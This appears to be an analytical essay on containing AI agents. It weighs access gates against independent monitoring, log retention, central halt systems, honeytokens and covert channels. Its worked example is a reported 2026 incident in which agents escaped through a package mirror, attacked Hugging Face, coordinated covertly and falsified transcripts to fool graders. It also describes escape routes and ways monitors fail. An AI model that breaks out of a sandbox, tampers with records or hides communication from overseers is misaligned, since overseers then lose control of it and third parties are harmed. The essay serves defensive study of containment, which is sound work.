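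In the running example, suppose each agent contacts the package mirror once every ten minutes on average, and all of them use one shared account. The mirror then receives 100 requests a minute. If its clock and the model service's clock differ by up to two seconds, an investigator who wants to match one tool call to its request has to search a four-second window, which will contain about seven unrelated requests. If the clocks are within ten milliseconds of each other, an unrelated request falls into the window about once in 30 searches.

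When an action's effects may appear hours later, it works better for the scaffold to attach a task number to every action, and for the host, the mirror and the repository to copy this number into their logs. The agent must not be able to change the number, or it could attribute its actions to another task.

Joined records are most valuable when each step in a course of action looks harmless. Suppose the company has reopened the mirror for approved packages, and the agent is working on the slow data-loading routine in sandbox 212. The sandbox contains a copy of real customer orders so that the agent can test the routine on realistic data. Three records appear over one morning.

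| Time | Record | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Mirror: sandbox 212 fetches the new compression library. | The library is on the approved list, and the task calls for it. |
| 10:47 | Host: a program in sandbox 212 reads the customer orders and writes a four-megabyte file. | The task is to load this data faster, and the company deletes the sandbox when the task ends. |
| 11:20 | Repository: the agent's change includes a four-megabyte test file. | Many changes include test files, and a reviewer can't read this one by eye. |

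The task number links all three. The host and the repository also record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and the two match. The host's process record shows that a program from the library fetched at 10:02 wrote the file. The test file is therefore a compressed copy of customer orders, and if the reviewer accepts the change, every employee and agent with access to the repository will be able to read it.

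The investigator needs all three records. Without the mirror's record, they would not know that the program compresses data, and the file could just as easily contain timing results. Without the host's record, they would not know where the file in the repository came from. Without the repository's record, they would assume that the file disappeared with the sandbox. A gate at any one of these places would have had little basis for blocking what it saw.

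The joined records aren't enough to tell whether the agent meant harm. It may only have wanted a realistic test. Its prompts and chain of thought, stored under the same task number, might settle the question, although a model may not write down its reasons. Without any records, nobody can begin to answer the question. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that month, describes agents working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. One of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

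Joining records also narrows the search. Suppose the company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, and each of the three kinds of record appears in a tenth of them. An analyst who followed up any one kind would have to examine 100 tasks a day. If the three kinds occur independently, only one task a day would have all three on average. The real number would be higher, since an agent that installs a compression library is more likely than others to write compressed files. Staff may still be unable to keep up with the tasks that remain.

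This method can fail if a single record is missing. Suppose the three records come from separate machines, and the company logs 81% of its machines, like the agency that only just reaches the "Advanced" level. If the gaps are random, the chance of having all three records is 0.81<sup>3</sup>, or about 53%. This is the best argument for complete logging, because each gap hurts a defender who relies on joined records much more than one who relies on single alarms.

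A task number also isn't enough if several agents work together, because one might write the file and another submit it under a different task number. The file's fingerprint would still match, so the company needs identifiers for files and credentials as well as for tasks.

### How long to keep them

Most AI developers receive requests from outside customers as well as from their own agents, and monitoring the customers' requests requires linking records over time. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. It argues that each request in a hacking campaign or an attempt to develop a biological weapon may look harmless even though the whole sequence looks harmful. A monitor that checks each request and then discards it can't detect such a sequence, however accurate it is on single requests.

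Anthropic also argues that retention protects customers. Someone who steals a customer's account or API key can use the model to attack that customer's systems, data or staff. Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. This is direct evidence for keeping some history, though it doesn't show that 30 days is better than 10 or 90.

Some customers object to recording everything because they chose Anthropic on the understanding that it would keep nothing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says Anthropic expects some heavily regulated organisations to leave over the change. Prompts can contain medical records, source code or legal advice, and storing them exposes that information to theft. The objection is weaker for the company in the running example because it owns the agents and most of the data.

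Thirty days of retention is reasonable for detecting a campaign in progress but short for investigating one afterwards. A campaign of four steps spaced 15 days apart lasts 45 days, so a 30-day store holds at most three of the steps at once. In the Exchange case, the intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The earliest of Anthropic's own incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and the company could reconstruct it only because the evaluation transcripts still existed. Vought's memo similarly separates six months of searchable logs for monitoring from a year of retrievable logs for investigations.

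The company could keep different parts of a record for different periods. Suppose its 1,000 sandboxes each produce a gigabyte of records a day, or one terabyte in total. Keeping everything for 30 days takes 30 terabytes, and keeping it for 30 months takes more than 900. But the task numbers, times, accounts and file fingerprints that link the records might make up only 1% of the volume. The company could delete the full contents after 30 days and keep these links for a year, which would take less than four additional terabytes. An investigator who found the customer orders in the repository six months later could still trace them to sandbox 212, although the agent's reasoning would be gone.

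## The case for combining a gate with independent monitoring

A third position is that a company should use both a gate and records. The gate closes most paths, so there are fewer to watch, and the records show when the gate has failed. OpenAI came to this view after the July incident. In its technical report, OpenAI warns that models may attack the security controls themselves and concludes that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls.

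In the running example, suppose the company's 1,000 agents had free access to the internet and each opened 200 connections a day. A monitor would have to check 200,000 connections a day, and even with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, it would flag about 200 harmless ones. If the sandboxes have no route to the internet, the monitor only has to raise an alarm whenever a connection succeeds. OpenAI now does this in its research clusters, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it pages security staff and stops the job automatically.

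The paths that stay open still need closer inspection. OpenAI checks its approved connections for intrusions, data leaving the environment and unusual traffic volumes. The company in the example would have to do the same for the relay to the model service and for the service that collects finished code.

### What a second layer adds

The benefit depends on how often the monitor misses an escape that has already defeated the gate:

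P(both miss) = P(gate fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the gate failed)

If the gate fails in 1% of serious escape attempts and the monitor misses 20% of the escapes that follow, both fail in 0.2% of attempts. The 20% figure assumes that whatever defeated the gate left the monitor intact. If half of the compromises that open the gate also ruin the monitor's records, the monitor misses all of those and 20% of the rest. Its miss rate is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%, and both layers fail in 0.6% of attempts. If every such compromise ruins the records, both layers fail in 1% of attempts, the same rate as the gate alone.

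| Share of gate compromises that also ruin the records | Monitor's miss rate once the gate has failed | Both miss | Unnoticed escapes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Half | 60% | 0.6% | 60 |
| All | 100% | 1% | 100 |

In the middle row, separating the layers helps more than improving the monitor's classifier. Halving the ordinary miss rate to 10% would lower the 60% only to 55%, while halving the share of compromises that reach the records would lower it to 40%.

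To measure this miss rate, a company has to weaken the gate on purpose before testing its monitor. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation of this kind, which Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment. A model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

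Simple measures reduced that rate by up to 96%, which would lower a rate of 33% to about 1.3%. Anthropic tried telling the model the sandbox's rules, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and checking its actions with auto mode before they ran. The first two help only if the model tends to follow instructions, so a defender who plans for a hostile model can count only on auto mode.

The July incident offers mixed evidence on whether records survive a failure of the gate. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Yet the falsified tool calls that Charnock and colleagues describe reached some of the transcripts that outside investigators reviewed. Neither finding is a good guide to how a hostile model would behave, because OpenAI's models were mostly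 trying to fool automated graders, and a model that wanted to hide its actions from the security team might attack different records.

The formula also omits whether anyone stops the agent. If the monitor catches 80% of escapes but the company halts only half of those in time, 60% of escapes are not stopped in time. Losing half the records would have the same effect. In September 2026 an OpenAI monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes of an escape. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

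### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new design meant to prevent an agent that compromises one workload or supporting service from thereby gaining access to the internet or other internal networks. High-risk code therefore has to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates it from the physical one. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and across the whole cluster, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox still faces the cluster's controls.

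OpenAI is also adding controls that stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. Without these controls, an intruder who could rewrite the rules might get through both sets at once. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing services that the sandboxes can still reach, because in July an agent whose direct connection had failed went out through the package mirror instead.

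The monitoring has several layers too. All research environments share a baseline that covers account permissions, network activity and the control plane (the software that manages the machines). Sensors on the hosts detect unusual workloads and programs that gain privileges they should not have, so they could reveal an escape even if the network records were missing or wrong.

OpenAI is also adding automated probers, programs that regularly test whether the controls still work. It says gaps often open by accident, through one person's error or several unrelated changes over days or weeks. A gate's failure rate therefore depends heavily on how quickly somebody finds each gap. Suppose a new gap opens on average 100 days after the last one closed. If finding and closing each gap takes one day, the gate has a gap about 1% of the time. If it takes 30 days, that rises to about 23%. Probers can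 also test the monitor by attempting a forbidden connection and checking that an alert follows.

OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access by November 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or break through the training environment's boundaries. Their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. These results support the decision not to rely on any one boundary.

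日本時事新聞 reports that once a model leaves the research clusters, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. Before release, employees try out new models in their ordinary work, where a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI pays particular attention at this stage to attempts to move data out of the company.

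If the gate permits a kind of activity, it never stops harmful cases of it, so P(gate fails) in the formula is 100%. The chance that both layers miss is then the monitor's miss rate, which is 20% with the figures above. That is 100 times the chance for a closed sandbox with independent records.

### A central halt system

The two and a half hours in September show why detection must be paired with a reliable way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job using a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

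*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, a 2026 article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. When that job next asks for model output, the inference engine, which runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The halt works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs.

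The 35 seconds come from a cache that stores recent permissions so that the engine doesn't have to look up each one again. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. Stored approvals are a long-standing weakness of complete mediation. If each of the 1,000 agents in the running example makes a tool call every ten seconds, up to 3,500 more calls could go through after an order to halt them all. With a delay of two and a half hours, the number would be 900,000.

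Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses requests from all frontier research jobs until Control Room is working again. An agent that attacked it would therefore probably halt its own work as well as the other jobs. However, an ordinary fault also stops all of that research, and frequent faults would put staff under pressure to create a bypass. The shutdown also leaves scripts running on the hosts, as does any halt at the model service.

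### Anthropic's layers and tripwires

Anthropic did much of the work on its own clusters before the July incidents. In April it began a company-wide effort that blocked outbound traffic by default, retired some shared internal services and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. It also expanded host-level observability so that staff could see unexpected behaviour as it happened. The company concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

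The classifier that Anthropic added after July to block escape attempts also responds when a model unexpectedly obtains internet access, so it can catch a gate left open by mistake. Outside testers should run a monitor that is given the permitted scope of the exercise and reads the model's thinking, actions and network activity. Such a monitor can recognise a forbidden target even if the network allows the connection.

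Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If the classifier ended every attempt it detected during this stage, only the attempts it missed could earn a reward, and the model might learn to evade it, raising the miss rate as training continued. Anthropic modified the classifier for reinforcement learning to avoid creating this incentive and has resumed most of this training.

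It also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In runs that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It found several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. If mistakes usually cause the failures, the records probably survive more often than they would in an attack, and the first row of the table is closer to the truth than the second. But the search could find only what its automated monitors recognised.

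Both companies are adding tripwires. A common type is the honeytoken, a fake credential or file with no legitimate use. An agent that uses one has gone somewhere its task did not require, so false alarms should be rare. The company in the running example could put a fake database password on each host, outside the sandbox. An agent speeding up a data-loading routine has no reason to access it.

Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines decoys called honeytokens with inference hooks, which are checks built into the process that runs the model. A triggered honeytoken can then stop the agent as well as raise an alarm. *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that honeytokens would have interrupted 93% of escapes in a replay of tests in deliberately weak setups.

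The remaining 7% is a miss rate measured after the gate has failed, as the formula requires. If the gate fails 1% of the time, both fail 0.07% of the time. Honeytokens also work without any judgment of an agent's intent, so they may catch escapes that a text classifier misses. If a classifier that misses 20% of escapes and honeytokens that miss 7% fail independently, together they miss 1.4%. But a replay can't show how a model would act if it suspected that some credentials were fake, so the real miss rate against a hostile model is probably higher.

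### Cost, shared parts and neglect

Critics object that two layers are expensive and slow down useful work. OpenAI admits that its new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, many workloads for Astra, then its next major model, were still paused because they did not yet meet the new requirements. Monitoring also added roughly a fifth to the compute used for the inference it covered. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

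Supporters reply that a company can reserve the strictest measures for its riskiest work, as OpenAI does for Astra and for all cybersecurity workloads. A gate without a monitor would also have to fail five times less often to match the 0.2% in the example, and it is hard to show that a complicated gate is that good. Failures interrupt work too. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. These replies are convincing for a large developer with dangerous models, but less so for a small company whose agents do routine work, because it can't spare 150 engineers and has less to lose from an escape.

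A more serious objection is that supposedly separate layers often share parts. In the running example, the host collects each sandbox's logs from outside. An agent that takes over the host therefore controls both the sandbox boundary and the collector. Shared credentials have the same effect. In July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used a single credential for the package mirror.

The company can reduce this dependence without duplicating every system. If each host immediately sends its records to a log store with the protections requested in Young's memo, an intruder could stop new records but not erase old ones. Network equipment outside the host could keep its own record of connections. Some dependence will remain, because the same staff and suppliers usually maintain both layers.

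The model itself can also be a shared part. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. In the worst case that Phuong and colleagues plan for, an untrusted model testing the sandbox might leave a gap unreported to help other copies of itself. People can check any gap it reports, whatever its motives. If it reports none, that is much weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, so a company that relies on such tests should also use people, fixed programs or a different model.

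The last objection is that people neglect one safeguard when they know there is another. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Many of those approvals were presumably correct, so 93% is not an error rate. Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. In both cases, people became careless about a check they saw often. This does not show that engineers maintain a gate less carefully once they have a monitor, though that is plausible.

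A company would have to neglect its gate severely to cancel the benefit of adding an independent monitor. If the monitor misses 20% of what gets past the gate, the gate's failure rate would have to rise from 1% to 5% before the two layers together did no better than the original gate alone. If the layers share parts and the monitor misses 60%, a rise to about 1.7% is enough. A company that adds a poorly separated monitor and then relaxes its gate even slightly could easily end up less safe than before.

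The remedy is to hold each layer to its own standard. Staff can test the gate as if there were no monitor, and test the monitor with the gate deliberately weakened, as in Siren. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to be safety cases, comprehensive arguments from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. The documents could be required to include separate failure rates for the gate and the monitor, and a list of every account, machine and service the two share.

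## Whether an enforcement point holds against a capable model

The earlier worked examples assumed that a gate fails in 1% of serious escape attempts. Nobody has measured that rate for a capable model, and it must vary widely between gates. The best evidence comes from the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

### The sandbox and its permitted path

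The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure their full capability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block such work in its released models. Each run had its own container, a lightweight sandbox, with a shell and other ordinary tools.

According to OpenAI's technical report, these containers had no direct internet access. They could reach an internal package service, a commercial product called Artifactory that OpenAI hosted itself, which could fetch software from the internet for them. OpenAI chose this design so that agents could install what they needed with less outside contact and fewer breakdowns. The package mirror in the running example serves the same purpose. Agents misused the service to reach the internet and to exchange messages with one another.

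The block on direct connections worked at least once, on July 9, when it stopped an agent that had full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent later got out through the package service, so the failure was in the exception to the block. A single refusal is thin evidence that the simple rule of refusing everything would have held for long.

### What the defenders noticed

OpenAI's investigators later found that agents first wrote a file to the package service on April 20. The table shows what the company's staff and tools detected at the time.

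| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
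| July 4–7 | Overloaded the package service until it went down | Responders found that somebody had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the evaluations. |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice. |
| July 19 | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | A security tool raised an alert. About five and a half hours later, staff began stopping the runs. They found the link to Hugging Face the next day. |

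Despite the repair in early July, agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The rebuild had also wiped the agents' message board as a side effect, but they soon set up another.

OpenAI's tools never flagged the intrusion into Hugging Face. The July 19 alert came about eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access, and it concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's network. By then, Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and OpenAI, as a customer, had asked it whether OpenAI's data was affected. In its first public account, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's own security team and agents had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems.

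Slow detection mattered because the agents moved quickly. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. An alert the next morning would have come too late to prevent most of that.

### The scale, and what outsiders could check

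Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board.

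A gate is much harder to secure against this many agents. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would find a way out if it worked alone. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999<sup>20,000</sup>, or about 86%. The agents in July could also pass on what they learned, so one success was enough for hundreds of them.

Most of the pressure on the gate came from tasks the agents could not do. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

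A defender can therefore make agents try to get past a gate much less often by removing impossible tasks and stating the limits clearly. The company in the running example already benefits, because an agent can nearly always make some progress on a slow data-loading routine. But this helps only with agents that break rules to finish their work. A model with a hostile aim of its own would test the gate whatever its task, and probably more quietly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that discussed tampering with their transcripts aimed to fool an automated scorer, and saw none that aimed to fool people.

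The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the account of the alerts and responses comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired. OpenAI also set the review period, June 26 to July 13, which excludes the May warning and the July 19 attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions.

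Wijk and colleagues also read very little of the raw material themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million message board entries. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, spending about $400,000 on model usage. That model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and siding with the agents it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

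The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Any error in the total of 1,200 agents is probably too small to affect the judgment of whether the gate held.

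### Which of the reference monitor's conditions failed

Anderson required a reference monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The package service met none of these conditions.

The service was far too large to verify, since a service of this kind handles many software formats, keeps user accounts, accepts add-ons and fetches files from outside sources. Agents found several previously unknown flaws in different parts of it. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the testers had missed something, as one would expect from Anderson's argument about failed break-ins. The repair in July had the same weakness, because OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and nobody could say how many others there were.

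The service that was supposed to limit the agents did not resist tampering either. Agents obtained administrator rights over it on June 26, which gave them partial control, and kept those rights until OpenAI took it offline on July 5.

The failure to check every access is less obvious, because the agents' package traffic did go through the service as intended. But the service could open its own connections to the internet, and agents got it to contact sites unrelated to packages. OpenAI's network controls stopped a sandbox from connecting directly but let the service connect on the sandbox's behalf. Cheswick and Bellovin had warned about this kind of problem, in which one machine gains access through the trust placed in another. Because many workloads shared a credential, the service also had no reliable way to apply different rules to different agents.

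A second, much smaller gate, a firewall beyond the service, could have covered that gap by allowing connections only to a short list of package sources. Agents who controlled the service would still have been confined to those sources. OpenAI now limits outgoing connections from its research clusters to approved destinations. The company in the running example could do this for its mirror in an afternoon, without having to trust the mirror's code.

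Some engineers doubt that any such boundary lasts. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist argues that containers do not really contain anything, because the operating-system kernel beneath them has flaws, and that limited network access soon widens. The events of July 19 support this view, since agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and created new public entry points to it, potentially exposing some internal systems to internet traffic. Keeping the network rules short helps little if agents can reach the software that sets them.

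So the incident is strong evidence against using a large shared service as a gate, but weak evidence about gates that meet Anderson's conditions, because OpenAI did not have one. Defenders of gates can fairly point this out, but it also limits their case, because most organisations want their agents to install packages, search documentation and use shared tools, and nearly all the services that provide these things are large.

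### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

Advocates of recording everything can reply that OpenAI had suitable chain-of-thought monitors but did not run them here. A monitor that read the agents' text would have had plenty of evidence, because many of them wrote openly about what they were doing. One that declined to join in called it "clearly infrastructure hacking".

OpenAI claimed in late August that its later monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. By then it had used the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, and a monitor will naturally do well on a case used to improve it. OpenAI also gives no figure for how many harmless runs would have set off the same alarm that week. If there were hundreds, the alert that mattered could easily have waited a day for review. The claim is still plausible, given how explicit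 the agents were, but it does not establish how the system would perform on an attack that nobody has studied yet.

A blocking monitor might have done better. In preliminary tests, OpenAI ran its auto-review system on some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. But OpenAI had deliberately left its production safeguards off, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The sandbox therefore has the least backup during tests of dangerous abilities, when it is under the most pressure. A monitor that watches only for attempts to leave the sandbox would avoid this conflict, because it need not interfere with the assigned task.

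More monitoring would not have fixed how OpenAI responded to the alerts it did receive. On June 27 the tool worked, and responders correctly determined that an evaluation was using the package service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. On-call staff then let the run continue, though OpenAI still had two weeks to prevent the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI agrees that some should have led to an earlier response.

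By July 5, people at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages on a message board, forbidden internet access, scanning of the internal network and a takeover of the package service. But one team knew about the messages and the internet access, on-call staff had dealt with the scanning, and the leaders who responded to the takeover didn't know about the message board. Anyone who had combined these observations would have had good reason to keep the evaluations closed on July 7. Combining them would have required a shared incident file and a rule about who must read it, but no new sensor. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* is therefore only partly right to suggest that the main lesson is how little defenders can see of what agents do.

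The incident is also evidence against combining a gate with monitoring, at least when the two share parts. On July 19 agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's research systems, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. An agent that used such credentials to interfere with the tool might have disabled both the boundary and the alarm. OpenAI was somewhat lucky that the alert came before the agents read the credentials.

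### An open door at Anthropic

The three incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30 provide much less evidence about whether gates hold, although they looked similar in the news. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the models did not technically escape, because internet access had been left open by mistake. A much weaker model could have used the same connection.

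The testers' prompts made the open connection a worse problem. According to Anthropic, they described the environment as simulated and without internet access. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. When the models saw signs that they were on the real internet, they may have explained them away. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction stays clear even if the network is misconfigured, whereas the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

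Anthropic did not discover these incidents through its own monitoring. It began investigating only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. An automated check that let each evaluation start only after a test connection from the sandbox had failed would have revealed the problem on the first day. Such a check is among the easiest safeguards to implement. It would not have caught the flaws in OpenAI's package service, because direct connections from those sandboxes did fail.

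The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The test deliberately gave the model internet access, so there was no boundary to break, and the only safeguards were monitoring and the model's own restraint. The same is true for any organisation whose agents need the open internet.

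### The September escape

OpenAI's next failure came on September 20, after it had begun to rebuild its defences. A research model was doing a web-search training task, and the system was supposed to send all its requests to an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) counts this as the second sandbox escape in three months.

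OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected this promptly, but the run continued because the shutdown failed. The pause that followed, until October 1, also covered tool use by the most capable models. It was separate from the pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI had announced in August.

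| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, reported July 30 | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the boundary failed | Unknown flaws in a large permitted service | A third party left internet access open | A gap in network filtering |
| Time from internet access to detection | About 11.5 days | About three months for the earliest case | 15 minutes |
| Would a routine connection test have found it? | No | Yes | Only if it tried the same gap |

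Between July and September, OpenAI's detection improved far more than its gates did. In July, about 282 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first steps to stop them. In September, the comparable delay was under three hours, even with a broken shutdown. The September model was also not working on a hacking task, so better monitoring explains only part of the difference in harm. But the comparison still supports expecting a gate to fail and preparing for it.

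OpenAI's next step was to remove the exception, Campbell (2026) reported on October 23 in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This is the most direct remedy for the July incident, but it does not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI's own red-teaming models found new paths to the internet.

### What would settle the question

A long run of failed attacks on a simple gate would be good evidence that it holds. If *n* independent attempts all fail, a defender can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents in the running example does one task a day, and one task in 1,000 leads to a serious escape attempt, which makes 365 attempts a year. To keep the chance of an escape below 1% a year, the success rate per attempt has to be below about one in 36,500. To show that with 95% confidence, the company would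 need about 110,000 independent attempts with no successes.

That number is large but not absurd, given that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single set of experiments. If every task led to a serious attempt, as it might with a hostile model, the company would need about 110 million. The formula also treats attempts as independent, but a thousand copies of one model that all try the same five ideas provide little more evidence than five attempts.

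The attackers in such a test would also have to resemble those of July, with days to work, tasks they can't solve and a way to share what they learn. A short test of isolated agents could miss an escape that takes hundreds of them. The target should be a sandbox whose only connection is a short relay that engineers have verified, so that a failure would be evidence against enforcement points in general and not just against a more complicated service. The test would have to be repeated for every stronger model.

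Developers could publish much of the relevant evidence now. OpenAI has described the kinds of weakness that its attacking models found, but it would be more useful to know how many attempts they made, how many succeeded each month, and whether successes became rarer after repairs. A steady decline in successes while the attackers grew stronger would be encouraging, whereas a constant supply of new escapes would suggest that the defenders are fixing individual weaknesses in a system that has many more, as OpenAI did with the package service in early July.

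Outside investigators also need permission to examine the safeguards. Anthropic plans an independent review with METR of its incidents, and OpenAI's early guidelines for safety cases have a section on investigating incidents. If either company let investigators compare its alerts with its network records, they could establish when each boundary failed and who knew about it. For July, almost everything known about these points comes from OpenAI's own statements.

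Two results would change the debate. If capable models broke out of a sandbox with a single verified relay, the strongest argument for gates would fail, and defenders would have to treat every boundary as only a delay. If such sandboxes held for a year or two while escapes continued through package services, web caches and configuration mistakes, the case for gates would hold for an agent that speeds up a data-loading routine with the libraries it already has, but not for one that has to search for a better library.

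## What a model can do through channels nobody watches

Even a sandbox that no agent can escape has to exchange some information with the outside world. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike poor work, which shows up in wrong results, a leak usually leaves no sign, so the customer has to prevent it in advance.

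Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the confined program can write and an outside program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. His example was the bill for its services, which could carry a few extra bits of information in the amount charged. Covert channels include the load a program puts on a shared machine.

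The running example has all three kinds of channel. Finished code leaves through a legitimate channel, as does text sent to the model service. The package mirror is a storage channel if one sandbox can leave a file there for another, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Covert channels can arise wherever several sandboxes share a physical machine. Closing two kinds achieves little if the same information can leave through the third.

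Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close nearly every channel, but Lampson thought this impractical because programs depend on the operating system for almost everything they do. He proposed a workable rule that lets a confined program call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts not to leak. For the company, the trusted programs would include the relay, the host software and the service that collects finished code. The designers of these programs would have to list every possible channel and block each one, and Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously even for a moderately complex system.

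Noise does not close a channel either, because, as Lampson pointed out, a program can send information reliably through even a tiny effect on the system, though perhaps very slowly. He therefore suggested an easier option for customers who could accept some leakage, which was to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

### Thresholds for channels that remain

The US Defense Department set bandwidth thresholds for covert channels in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, first published in 1983. A chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes bandwidth above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. Under the guideline, systems should also be able to record the use of any channel that can exceed one bit every ten seconds, wherever possible.

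The guideline tolerates slow channels because many are deeply embedded in a system's design, and slowing them further often slows legitimate work too. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* adds that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Engineers who look only for bugs will therefore miss most covert channels.

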